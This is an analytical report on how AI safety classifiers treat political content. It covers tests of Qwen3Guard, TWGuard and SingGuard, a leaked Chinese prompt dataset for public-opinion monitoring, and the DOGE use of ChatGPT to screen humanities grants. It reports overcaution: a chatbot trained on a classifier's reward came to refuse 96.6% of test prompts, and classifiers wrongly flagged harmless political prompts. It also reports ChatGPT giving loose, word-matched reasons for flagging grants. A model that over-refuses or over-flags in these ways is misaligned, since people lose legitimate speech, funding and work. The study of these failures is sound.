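On prompts, loose mode scores lower than flagging everything would, so it must miss many prompts that Alibaba considers harmful. Switching from strict to loose lowers the score by 16 points here, but by only about 3 on a Chinese translation of WildGuard's general safety test. Loose mode seems to relax the political category more than many others, though it also lowers the score on Aegis, an English safety benchmark, by 15 points.

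A classifier's judgements can also influence other models through training. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to train a chatbot, giving it a safety reward only when the classifier labelled both its reasoning and its reply "safe", so "controversial" earned nothing. With no other reward, the chatbot's refusal rate on a test of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second version, also rewarded for helpfulness and penalised for refusals, refused 5.3% of the prompts. The training prompts came from a jailbreaking dataset, so this doesn't show that political caution spreads in the same way, but a developer using strict mode as a reward has reason to check for it.

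### A test in Taiwan

Zhao and colleagues warn that Qwen3Guard may not account for regional laws and norms. Taiwan is a good place to test this, because people there speak Mandarin but discuss politics much more freely than in mainland China.

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), researchers at the Taiwanese telecoms company Chunghwa Telecom, describe such a test in *TWGuard*. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 prompts from conversations with a Taiwanese virtual assistant and from a busy discussion board to produce a local classifier, TWGuard. They then compared it with existing classifiers on 665 other prompts from the same sources, of which 20% were unsafe, leaving about 532 safe prompts for measuring false positives.

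| Classifier | False positive rate | Safe prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.070 | about 37 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 0.039 | 21 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.026 | 14 |
| TWGuard | 0.002 | 1 |

Chu and colleagues read all 21 of Qwen3Guard's false positives in this test and found that 18 (about 86%) involved political topics. They had selected only prompts that TWGuard got right, which could have left out errors that both models made. It left out none, since a false positive rate of 0.039 on 532 prompts is 21 errors.

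One of the prompts was a request for a chatbot to play Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and its implications for Taiwan. Alibaba's definition might cover this if inventing a statement by a public figure counts as false information. But the role-play is explicit, so the statement seems unlikely to deceive anyone.

Most of these errors were probably prompts that Qwen3Guard labeled "controversial", which strict mode flags. Chu and colleagues say strict mode triples the false positive rate, which implies about 7 errors in loose mode and about 14 more from the "controversial" label. Qwen3Guard would then have applied the label to those 14 prompts roughly as Alibaba intended.

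Chu and colleagues don't say how many of the 532 prompts were political, so we can't calculate how often Qwen3Guard wrongly flags harmless political prompts. The rate would be 18% if 100 of them were political and 6% if 300 were.

There are also reasons to expect TWGuard to do well. The same team built its training data and the test. The team took the safe prompts in its data from those that automated moderation tools had scored as low in toxicity, and a tool that only looks for toxicity would pass most political discussion. gpt-oss-safeguard, an American model, had the highest false positive rate when run with Llama Guard's prompt template. The researchers didn't analyse its errors by topic, so the errors may have had nothing to do with politics.

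Suppose a service receives a million messages and 7.18% are unsafe, as in the Taiwanese data. Of the 928,200 safe messages, Qwen3Guard in strict mode would wrongly flag about 36,000 and TWGuard about 1,900. Even if Qwen3Guard caught every unsafe message, a third of its flags would be wrong. If the political share of its errors stayed the same, about 31,000 of those 36,000 messages would be political.

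TWGuard's figure of 1,900 is very uncertain because it is based on a single error. The result on 532 prompts is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1%, which would mean more than 9,000 wrong flags. The 7.18% is also partly artificial, since the researchers generated almost half of the unsafe prompts to fill out their data.

Local training can work with fairly little data. A version of TWGuard trained on only 1,078 prompts had a false positive rate of 0.017, less than half of Qwen3Guard's. This shows that a classifier can learn to handle Taiwanese prompts well. But TWGuard started from Llama Guard 3, whose only political category concerns elections, so the test doesn't establish whether retraining would remove a political judgement already built into a model.

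### Turning categories on and off

Wang and Li (2025) object in *OpenGuardrails* that Qwen3Guard's modes force an operator to accept or reject all controversial content at once. Qwen3Guard names the category along with its verdict, so an operator could crudely work around this by writing software that ignores only the "Politically Sensitive Topics" flags. But this would also let through the deliberate falsehoods that the category is supposed to catch.

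OpenGuardrails lets the operator choose the active categories for each request. The OpenGuardrails paper gives the example of a creative-writing platform that turns off political filtering. As with Llama Guard, the operator can also set the threshold for flagging, which allows finer adjustments than Qwen3Guard's two modes.

Wang and Li don't report any tests with the political category turned off. Their benchmarks resemble Alibaba's but don't include PolST or any other political dataset. They also say that different legal and cultural requirements call for region-specific fine-tuning, which their company sells. Turning categories on or off is apparently not enough for some of the customers who would most want to change the political rules.

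Alibaba released a more flexible classifier in January 2026. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its 28 default categories. None has "political" in its name, but two clearly cover political content. "Social Disruption" includes incitement to riots and illegal assemblies, and "Extremist Ideological Trends" includes radical ideologies that advocate overthrowing established systems.

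Like Qwen3Guard's prompt, SingGuard's contains only the names of the default categories, and the model learned their definitions in training. But operators of the larger, eight-billion-parameter version can add a category with a written definition, or widen or narrow an existing one. For example, an operator could limit "Social Disruption" to incitement to violence, which should let the march post through.

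The operator can also set a separate threshold for each category. The model gives a probability for the category it chooses, so a threshold above 1 would turn "Social Disruption" off. This is more reliable than an instruction because the operator's software enforces it. But the model returns only the most relevant category, so if a post incites a riot and also threatens someone, turning off "Social Disruption" could hide the threat.

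Lin and colleagues tested new rules and edited rules separately. On an e-commerce test with new rules, such as a ban on selling certain goods, YuFeng-XGuard reached an F1 of 0.91, with almost no false flags, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached 0.77. On a second test, which widened or narrowed existing categories, they scored 0.75 and 0.67.

The errors on the second test were mostly false flags. YuFeng-XGuard's recall was 0.89 but its precision was only 0.65, and gpt-oss-safeguard's figures were 0.95 and 0.52. The paper doesn't say what share of the test items were violations, but if it was half, YuFeng-XGuard wrongly flagged about 48% of the permitted content and gpt-oss-safeguard about 88%. The models seem to have trouble allowing content after an operator narrows a rule. The paper's examples concern guns, medicines, sexual content and restricted goods, so results for a narrowed political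 category might be better or worse.

### SingGuard's default political category

SingGuard, which Ant Group's AI Security Lab developed, judges text and images against whatever policy the operator supplies. If the operator supplies none, it uses a default policy with seven areas of risk. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, divide the area called "Politically Sensitive Content" into five parts:

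| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| F1. Political rumours | Invented or distorted claims about government bodies, policies, politicians, elections, international relations or laws |
| F2. Subversive political advocacy | Advocacy, propaganda or plans for overthrowing or fundamentally changing a political system |
| F3. Incitement of social division and unrest | Hatred on political or ideological grounds, and illegal assemblies, protests, riots or violent disorder |
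| F4. Distortion of sensitive historical events | Nihilistic, distorted or inflammatory accounts of sensitive events |
| F5. Attacks on political figures | Insults, defamation, malicious caricature, false private information and threats |

This is much broader than Qwen3Guard's written definition and closer to China's content requirements for AI services. Unlike Qwen3Guard's definition, F2 doesn't require a falsehood, so it could cover a peaceful campaign to replace a monarchy with a republic. F5 could cover a rude cartoon of a minister. The march post may fall under F3, depending on whether "illegal" applies to protests as well as assemblies.

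The default prompt is even broader because it reduces the five parts to one line that lists "political advocacy" without the word "subversive". Read literally, "political advocacy" would include a leaflet for any candidate in any election.

SingGuard may not interpret the line literally. For some of the training data, a larger model received detailed rules with sub-clauses and exceptions, and generated reasoning about each example. Bai and colleagues could then pair that reasoning with much shorter policies, sometimes little more than a list of titles. This should make SingGuard better at handling brief policies, but it may also lead SingGuard to apply Ant Group's detailed definition to a title such as "Politically Sensitive Content", even if the operator meant something else. An operator who wants a different political rule should probably give it a different name and define it fully.

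### Training on edited rules

Like Zentropi's contradictory examples for CoPE, SingGuard's training data pairs the same content with different rules and different labels. The main difference is that people wrote CoPE's policies, while language models produced and checked most of SingGuard's data. SingGuard's full dataset has about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 with images.

The team varied the policy shown to the model. Sometimes the model saw the whole default policy, and sometimes only part of it or a single rule, which might be irrelevant to the content. The team also merged, reworded and retitled rules so that the model couldn't depend on their order or exact phrasing.

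They then widened or narrowed a rule, added an exemption, changed what evidence or intent it required, or changed its priority over other rules, and worked out the correct label again. Language models also wrote completely new rules, on subjects such as sport or legal advice.

The post "The minister is a clown" breaks F5, but if the operator exempts insults that contain no threat, its correct label changes from unsafe to safe. "Join us on Saturday to clear the nettles" is safe under the default policy but becomes unsafe if the operator adds a rule against announcing events.

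SingGuard gives a verdict, reasons through the rules, and then gives a final answer, so its reasoning could end up merely defending the first verdict. To prevent this, Bai and colleagues next used reinforcement learning. They based the reward on the final answer, with 80% for the right verdict and 20% for the right rule, so reasoning that corrects a wrong first verdict can still earn the full reward. They also excluded the first token from the update.

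An operator can choose among three modes. Fast mode gives the verdict and the rule that was broken in about 0.43 seconds. Slow mode checks every rule in writing and takes 7.28 seconds. Hybrid mode writes out its reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain. It takes 0.67 seconds on average and is almost as accurate as slow mode.

In a published example of slow mode, the operator's policy includes a rule titled "Wildlife in Aquatic or Semi-Aquatic Environments", and the image shows a rhinoceros near water. SingGuard marks the rule as relevant but classifies the image as safe, because the policy doesn't define a neutral wildlife photograph as unsafe. This is sensible for most purposes. But if a gardening forum added only the title "Politics", SingGuard might recognise a political post and still let it through. The forum should state explicitly that political posts break the rule.

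### Rules added and rules removed

Bai and colleagues tested SingGuard on 2,000 examples with changed rules. Its overall accuracy in slow mode was 0.7415, compared with 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the general-purpose Alibaba model they used as a baseline. SingGuard's accuracy differed greatly depending on whether rules were added or removed.

The test has four cases with 500 examples each. The content is either harmful or harmless under the default policy, and the supplied policy either covers it with a new rule or does not cover it at all. Each supplied policy also includes one or more irrelevant rules as distractors.

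| Content under the default policy | Supplied policy | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B accuracy | SingGuard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A new rule covers it | Unsafe | 0.524 | 0.758 |
| Harmless | A new rule covers it | Unsafe | 0.380 | 0.570 |
| Harmful | No rule covers it | Safe | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| Harmless | No rule covers it | Safe | 0.944 | 0.916 |

All of the improvement comes from the first two rows, where the model has to enforce a new rule. SingGuard was slightly worse than the baseline when it had to let content through, scoring 0.722 against 0.738. That difference is only eight examples, so it could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the training made the model better at allowing content after the rule against it is removed.

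Recall rose from 45% to 66%, and the false positive rate rose from 16% to 18%. SingGuard still missed 43% of violations when the content was harmless by ordinary standards. A forum's ban on politics usually prohibits content of this kind.

The same results give a rough estimate of built-in judgement. This table shows how often each model flagged the content, assuming that it always returned a valid verdict:

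| Model and content | No rule covers it | A new rule covers it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 5.6% | 38.0% | 32.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmful | 26.2% | 52.4% | 26.2 points |
| SingGuard, harmless | 8.4% | 57.0% | 48.6 points |
| SingGuard, harmful | 27.8% | 75.8% | 48.0 points |

A perfectly steerable model would flag 0% in the first column and 100% in the second for every kind of content. SingGuard is closer to this than the baseline, because a matching rule changes its verdicts much more often.

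But when no rule applied, SingGuard was still 19 points more likely to flag harmful content than harmless content, compared with 21 points for the baseline. The training made SingGuard much more responsive to the rules it is given, but apparently did little to stop it from flagging harmful content that no rule covers.

These estimates are approximate because the four cases may use different content. Some of the wrong flags may also be defensible, because one of the remaining rules might still arguably cover the content after a specific rule is removed, as happened when OctoAI deleted the drugs category from Llama Guard's list. Language models wrote and checked the rules in this test and may have missed some of these overlaps.

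### What happens when the political rule goes

Bai and colleagues don't report separate results for political content in any of these cases, and there may be too few political examples for a precise estimate. Political terms make up 144 of the 2,124 keywords behind the benchmark. If political examples were equally common in the test of changed rules, each case would have only about 34.

For harmful content in general, SingGuard still flagged 28% of examples after the relevant rule was removed. The figure for politics could be lower, because much political speech looks harmless to a model that has no rule against it. It could also be higher, because SingGuard's training data included material on all five political parts. Chinese chat models also tend to refuse requests on sensitive Chinese topics, so a classifier built from similar models may flag those topics even without a rule.

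Some political content would remain forbidden even if an operator deleted the whole political section. SingGuard's default policy has separate rules against hate speech, rumours about public safety, and planning violent illegal assemblies. Most operators would want to keep these rules, but they make it harder to tell a correct flag from a leftover political judgement. SingGuard is supposed to cite one of the active rules for each flag, so a joke about a president that it still flagged might be logged under "Unethical Behavior".

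The published results show that some flagging persists after a rule is deleted, but they don't measure how much of it would be political. The data therefore don't support assuming that a classifier stops applying a political rule once it is deleted.

The 18 political prompts that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged in Taiwan would be a useful start for a direct test. A tester could run them through SingGuard with the default policy, then again without the political section, and count how many it still flagged. A reliable estimate would require a few hundred more prompts like these, including some that praise a government and some that criticise it.

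## A leaked Chinese dataset of prompts for sorting posts by political sensitivity

Alibaba and Ant Group published their classifiers, so anyone can test how they treat political content. It is much harder to find out whether Chinese companies or police use language models to sort posts, because operators rarely describe such systems. Some of the best evidence comes from a leaked dataset of prompts.

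Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the dataset on an unsecured server in China, and TechCrunch reported on it in March 2025. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), it takes up 300 GB and contains 133,000 pieces of content, with prompts for classifying and ranking them with a language model. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) gives a more detailed account, based on a small part of the data. The articles in it date from roughly February to December 2024.

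The dataset's two size figures, 300 GB and 133,000 items, are hard to reconcile. They work out to about 2.3 MB per item, but a 2,000-character Chinese article takes up only about 6 KB as plain text. Even with a long prompt attached to each one, 133,000 such articles would take up only a gigabyte or two. The rest could be images, logs, duplicates or uncounted text, so public descriptions of the dataset may cover only a small part of what was on the server.

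### How the prompt sorts an article

Each article comes with the same instruction to act as a careful annotator and assign the article to one of 38 categories, which the instruction describes. The model answers in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. The stated goal is to filter information for "public opinion monitoring", the Chinese term for systematically tracking online discussion, often so that officials can prevent trouble.

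Some of the categories are as ordinary as culture and sport. The prompt gives three of them the highest priority:

| Priority category | What it covers | Articles in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Information about military matters | A bulletin on goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers at the border; a warning that North Korea was making its region a "powder keg" |
| Social developments | Social problems, disputes over people's livelihoods, emergencies | A doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses; advice for families of people detained without charge by Shanghai police |
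| Current affairs | Political developments, including Taiwan's political situation | A claim that the US was reconsidering its use of Taiwan against China |

Taiwan's political situation is the only explicit example in any of the 38 categories.

All three categories depend on an article's subject, not the opinion it expresses. The bulletin about the soldiers and the "powder keg" article both count as military, although the first was part of a state media campaign and the second has since disappeared from the internet. China Media Project also found that an article's accuracy did not seem to affect how it was sorted.

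The prompt would probably put a Chinese version of "Join the march on Saturday against the new tax" in a priority category, along with a state newspaper's report condemning the march. In this respect it is closer to the gardening forum's ban on politics than to the state's rule against promoting unauthorised assemblies. To delete only the critical posts, an operator would then need a person or another prompt to judge what each post said about its subject.

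### Similarities to a policy-reading classifier

The leaked prompt resembles a policy-reading classifier in that it labels content by written criteria, which its operator can change by editing the text. The main difference is that it labels the content's subject, which then determines the priority, rather than whether the content breaks a rule.

The task doesn't need a specialised model. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, returned one of the listed categories when China Media Project gave it the prompt. A chatbot also has little reason to refuse, since people ask what an article is about for many innocent purposes. But this trial shows only that Ernie Bot will do the task and answer in the right format, and there are no public figures on how often any model chooses the right category.

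Some categories overlap. Articles about officials sentenced for corruption, for example, appeared under both social developments and current affairs. Zentropi would have rewritten a training policy with this problem. The overlap may hardly matter to a monitoring service, since both categories have top priority. Filing a report of police beating football fans under sport, an ordinary category, would be worse. A useful accuracy test would therefore measure how often priority articles end up in ordinary categories, and the reverse, as well as overall accuracy across all 38 categories.

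### Training data or live sorting?

Reports differ on what the items were for. Global Voices discusses the dataset while explaining how developers train Chinese models to censor their own output. It also quotes Xiao Qiang, who researches Chinese censorship at UC Berkeley, on what "an LLM trained on such instructions" could do for state control of information. China Media Project describes the items as articles that need labels, and explains that labelling is a step in training AI models, but it also thinks the system is automating the monitoring itself.

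If the operator was sorting new articles for analysts to read, the language model was the classifier. If the operator was instead collecting labels to train another model, as Alibaba did for Qwen3Guard, that model could be a fixed-category classifier.

The prompt's wording fits both explanations. Calling the model an annotator suggests it was producing training data, while the goal of filtering information for a monitoring service suggests live use. Knowing when the model processed each article would help, but neither account gives these times. Sorting within minutes of publication would point to live monitoring, and sorting months later in one large batch would point to training.

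It is also unclear who built the system. The server had a link to Baidu, but Baidu rents out computing services to other companies, so the link is weak evidence that Baidu made the dataset. China Media Project says it could not confirm Baidu as the source, but later writes that the data "strongly suggests" Baidu is automating work that human reviewers used to do. It found no official regulation that uses the three priority categories, and it doesn't know whether a company or a regulator chose them.

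The client might not have been the central government, or any government. Public opinion monitoring has been a commercial industry in China since about 2008, and it serves both officials and companies worried about their brands. Local governments made up 57% of its clients in 2013, according to a newspaper report that China Media Project cites. The priority given to military matters and Taiwan makes a state client more likely than a corporate one. Even so, the service may only have alerted its client to sensitive articles, leaving someone else to decide whether to delete them.

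### Requests to ChatGPT for monitoring tools

OpenAI has caught several users in China, or apparently linked to it, asking ChatGPT for help with monitoring tools. Its reports draw on what the users typed, so they are good evidence of the users' aims but much weaker evidence of what they built.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of accounts that wrote sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool would collect posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram and look for discussions of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. It would then pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had already reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the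 United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

One account in the group used ChatGPT to debug code for the tool. The code most often named Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model with open weights, as the model for the analysis. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on its own models and could not tell whether anyone had deployed the code. It banned the accounts under its policy against communications surveillance and unauthorised monitoring of individuals. The ban couldn't stop anyone from running a downloaded copy of Llama.

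OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes two more cases. In one, a user asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan platforms such as X, TikTok and Reddit for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content. Much of this is sorting by subject, as in the leaked prompt.

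The other user, who was probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs. The request is evidence of official interest in automated surveillance, but the system would have sorted people by their movements and records, not posts by their content.

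OpenAI banned both users. It could not confirm that any government body had used either tool, and it thought the activity came from individuals rather than from institutions adopting ChatGPT on a large scale.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes users who wrote in terms typical of China's public security system. They asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would collect "harmful" information posted by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI banned the accounts, though it couldn't establish which institution the users worked for.

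All three reports describe plans for automated monitoring, but none includes a policy text or a measure of how well a model applied one. A system for finding "harmful" posts would need a definition of harm, and its designers could put that definition in a prompt, train a classifier on examples, or use a list of keywords.

### Evidence of use by the state

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains the best evidence that Chinese police use language models for monitoring. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. According to one report, 300 people in the user's province worked on these operations.

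The user's reports also described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with open-weight models run locally. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images.

OpenAI could not confirm the claim about these models. It found online activity that closely matched some of the user's other claims, including an unusual hashtag attacking Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, and a fake obituary for a living dissident. These matches make the user more credible in general, but they involved propaganda and harassment, which outsiders can see. A police unit could sort other people's posts without leaving any public trace. A unit that experiments with a model also does not necessarily rely on it.

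The same case shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. ChatGPT declined to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the user later submitted a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI then banned the account. The operators had other models that they could run without an account that a foreign company could close.

Xiao (2025), in *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen*, reported on hundreds of pages of classified documents that a source leaked to the Australian broadcaster ABC. These documents are better evidence of AI's role in censorship than the NetAskari dataset, whose purpose is uncertain. But "AI" can also mean image recognition or a conventional text classifier, so the use of AI for censorship doesn't by itself show that a language model is reading written rules.

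A censored WeChat message raises the same difficulty, because WeChat could have blocked it with a keyword list, without using a language model. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) recounts that after microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and very long lives in September 2025, a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about "immortality" that never arrived. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, gives this as an example of censorship reaching private conversations.

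According to Law, large Chinese platforms use AI to scan posts, and human reviewers make the final decision, particularly in ambiguous cases. Law also cites the research group InterSecLab, which analysed leaked material on censorship technology that China exports. In those systems, AI flags suspicious users or patterns of network traffic, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the sensitivity. A prompt that sorts articles into priority categories would suit this arrangement, because a person can check the important ones before anyone acts.

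Some research on Chinese AI censorship examines what chatbots themselves will say. For example, *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on how Chinese language models censor politically sensitive images. That behaviour is little evidence of how well a model can sort other people's posts.

All the language models named in OpenAI's monitoring cases are general-purpose, and none is a dedicated safety classifier such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard. Operators may not need a dedicated classifier if a general model can sort posts well enough from a prompt. A dedicated one might help mainly by making the work cheaper, which could still be a good reason to use it when there are hundreds of thousands of posts to sort each day.

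## The ChatGPT screening of US humanities grants

In March 2025, two US officials used ChatGPT to look for humanities grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Far more is known about this case than about the leaked Chinese dataset, including who wrote the prompt and what happened to the grants. Recipients sued, and the court ordered the government to hand over its files. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It then produced about 3,700 more, which revealed the use of ChatGPT.

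The officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut spending. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Judge Colleen McMahon describes the screening in detail in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

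### What agency staff had already concluded

In executive orders that January, Trump told agencies to end funding for DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium or low for its connection to these subjects. They marked a grant "N/A" if they saw no connection.

Fox had separately searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The search terms did not include "white" or "heterosexual", according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Fox said this list played no part in the final selection.

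Fox received the staff ratings on 13 March and put the grants that staff had flagged on a list of DEI grants. Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more DEI grants among those marked "N/A", which people who knew the agency's work had already cleared.

### The prompt and its answers

Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox also told the model to begin with "Yes." or "No." and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Neither official read the grant applications.

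The prompt did not define DEI. When a lawyer asked how the model had understood the term, Fox answered, "I don't know."

One of the flagged grants gave the High Point Museum in North Carolina $349,000 to replace its heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* that ChatGPT answered "Yes" because better storage conditions fitted "the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". The answer was about 155 characters long, which exceeded the length limit.

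ChatGPT also flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a study of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It flagged a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, although both Republican and Democratic administrations have condemned that persecution.

### How many grants ChatGPT flagged

Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 descriptions, or 91%, but the court filings don't support this as the model's own rate. The list of 1,057 combined ChatGPT's flags with those of NEH staff. The total should also be 1,162, because the descriptions filled rows 2 to 1,163 of the spreadsheet.

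| Number of grants | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants labelled DEI by staff or ChatGPT |
| 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists for cancellation |
| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that DOGE kept |

ChatGPT's own rate can be estimated from the grants that nobody flagged. The table implies about 460 of these, while the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) puts the number at roughly 400. If Fox gave ChatGPT all the "N/A" grants and no others, the model answered "No" to those 400 to 460 and "Yes" to the other 700 to 760, a rate of 60% to 65%. Counting the answers in the spreadsheet, which is among the court exhibits listed on the council's website (ACLS, 2026), would give the exact figure.

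The 97% in some reports is the share of active grants that DOGE cancelled for any reason. A "Yes" from ChatGPT ruled out keeping a grant, but after listing the DEI grants, Fox and Cavanaugh also cancelled most of the unflagged ones, about 420 of 460 by the figures in the table. They spared a few that seemed to fit the administration's priorities, such as the papers of George Washington.

### What the case shows about ideological rules

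The words "relate at all" include even a slight connection. Most work in the humanities concerns some group's history or culture, so a model that looks for a link to diversity will usually find one. Similarly, if the gardening forum's owner asked whether a post related at all to politics, a complaint about compost prices might qualify.

Some of ChatGPT's answers were therefore reasonable replies to a bad question. It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed Black Americans, because the event had affected Black civil rights. That relates loosely to diversity, but NEH staff had used the much narrower test of whether a grant *promoted* DEI. Every flag on an "N/A" grant contradicts the staff's rating, but the difference in questions could explain the disagreement without any mistake by the model.

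Other answers are hard to defend under any definition. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" visitor experience, apparently because of that word. Zhang and colleagues found similar word-matching in much newer models.

The heating grants suggest that small differences in wording could change ChatGPT's verdict. Rogelberg counted 11 grants for heating equipment, and ChatGPT flagged only two. One was High Point's, which mentioned keeping its collections accessible. The other, from the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, concerned climate change, and ChatGPT cited environmental sustainability as the reason, though that isn't part of DEI on any usual definition.

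McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is possible, but if Fox submitted each description in a new conversation, the model had no earlier requests to infer this from. The wording of the question alone could explain many of the flags. The required format may also have contributed, because a model that has already written "Yes." has to justify that answer whether or not a good reason exists.

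A usable policy would have needed a definition and exceptions. It could, for example, have covered grants mainly for running diversity training and exempted research on a minority group's history. Zentropi required its training policies to be precise enough for independent readers to agree, and the grant-screening rule would probably have failed that test. Fox testified that a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI", but Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chair, didn't think that a Holocaust education programme was.

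Nobody measured ChatGPT's errors. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step", but neither Fox nor the government could point to a grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer. Two people could have independently labelled a random sample of 100 descriptions and compared their labels with ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT was wrong on half the descriptions, that sample would have put the error rate between about 40% and 60%, precise enough to show that the screening was unreliable.

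On 1 April McDonald warned Fox in writing that many of the projects were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI" and recommended keeping those whose stated rationale showed no DEI component. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation.

### How far this applies to dedicated classifiers

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, and Fox's one-line question was barely a policy. The case is therefore weak evidence of how accurately a policy-reading classifier would apply a well-written political rule. Steerability can't be measured from it either, because Fox used only one version of the rule.

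A dedicated classifier would still have trouble with an undefined term. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did much worse on Fatehkia and colleagues' undefined cultural norms than on their Vegan Respect policy.

But a classifier given only the letters "DEI" might have made the opposite error and let most of the grants through, like SingGuard when it was given only the title of a wildlife rule.

The case is also weak evidence of whether models would refuse such a task. ChatGPT answered the questions, but the prompt did not mention that a "Yes" could lead to a scholar losing a grant. A model might respond differently if told that the government would cancel every grant it flagged.

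The operators' failures are easier to generalise. Fox did not define the rule, check a sample or listen to McDonald, and a better classifier would not have changed that. Even a classifier that gives detailed reasons is of little use if the operator doesn't check whether they make sense.

### The ruling on viewpoint discrimination

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grant recipients without a trial. The judge found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants.

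Under the First Amendment, the government can choose its own messages and set lawful priorities for future grants. But McMahon found that NEH grants support the recipients' own speech, so the government could not withdraw them because it disliked the views they expressed. She called the case a "textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination".

Fox's question was literally about subject, not viewpoint, since a book attacking diversity programmes would also "relate" to DEI. McMahon nevertheless treated DEI as a viewpoint, citing an appeals court's statement that DEI conveys opposition to excluding historically disadvantaged groups. The judge also relied on the officials' purpose, which was to find and eliminate work they thought expressed disfavoured ideas.

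McMahon held that the coherence of the classifications made no difference, so a more accurate classifier would not have made the screening lawful. It would have kept the whaling museum off the DEI list, but it would also have been better at finding the grants that supported views the officials wanted to stop funding.

McMahon did not decide the claims under the law that bars "arbitrary and capricious" (unreasonable) decisions by government agencies, although Techdirt (2026) reported that McMahon had found the use of ChatGPT arbitrary and capricious. The ruling doesn't establish that an agency acts unlawfully whenever it uses a chatbot to sort documents.

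### Who is responsible for the classifications

The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. It said Fox had used the model only to bring out context in the grant descriptions.

McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. It then adopted ChatGPT's answers and rationales, and there was no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed them. Fox had also testified that he agreed with some of the classifications. McMahon compared the government's position to that of a lawyer who files invented case citations and blames the chatbot that produced them.

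This reasoning is strongest when the operator writes the rule, as Fox did. Responsibility could be harder to assign if an agency used a classifier's default political category without reading its definition. The agency would still have chosen the tool and acted on its output, but someone else would have written the rule. OpenAI was not a defendant, so McMahon did not have to decide whether a developer shares responsibility for how a government uses its model.

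The written prompt also helped to prove the officials' intent. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), the lawyer Jordan Ascher argues that the exchanges with ChatGPT made the government's discriminatory motive unusually clear. A policy-reading classifier needs a written criterion, whereas an official who sorts grants by hand may leave no record of one. A court can use that text only if the operator keeps it and hands it over.

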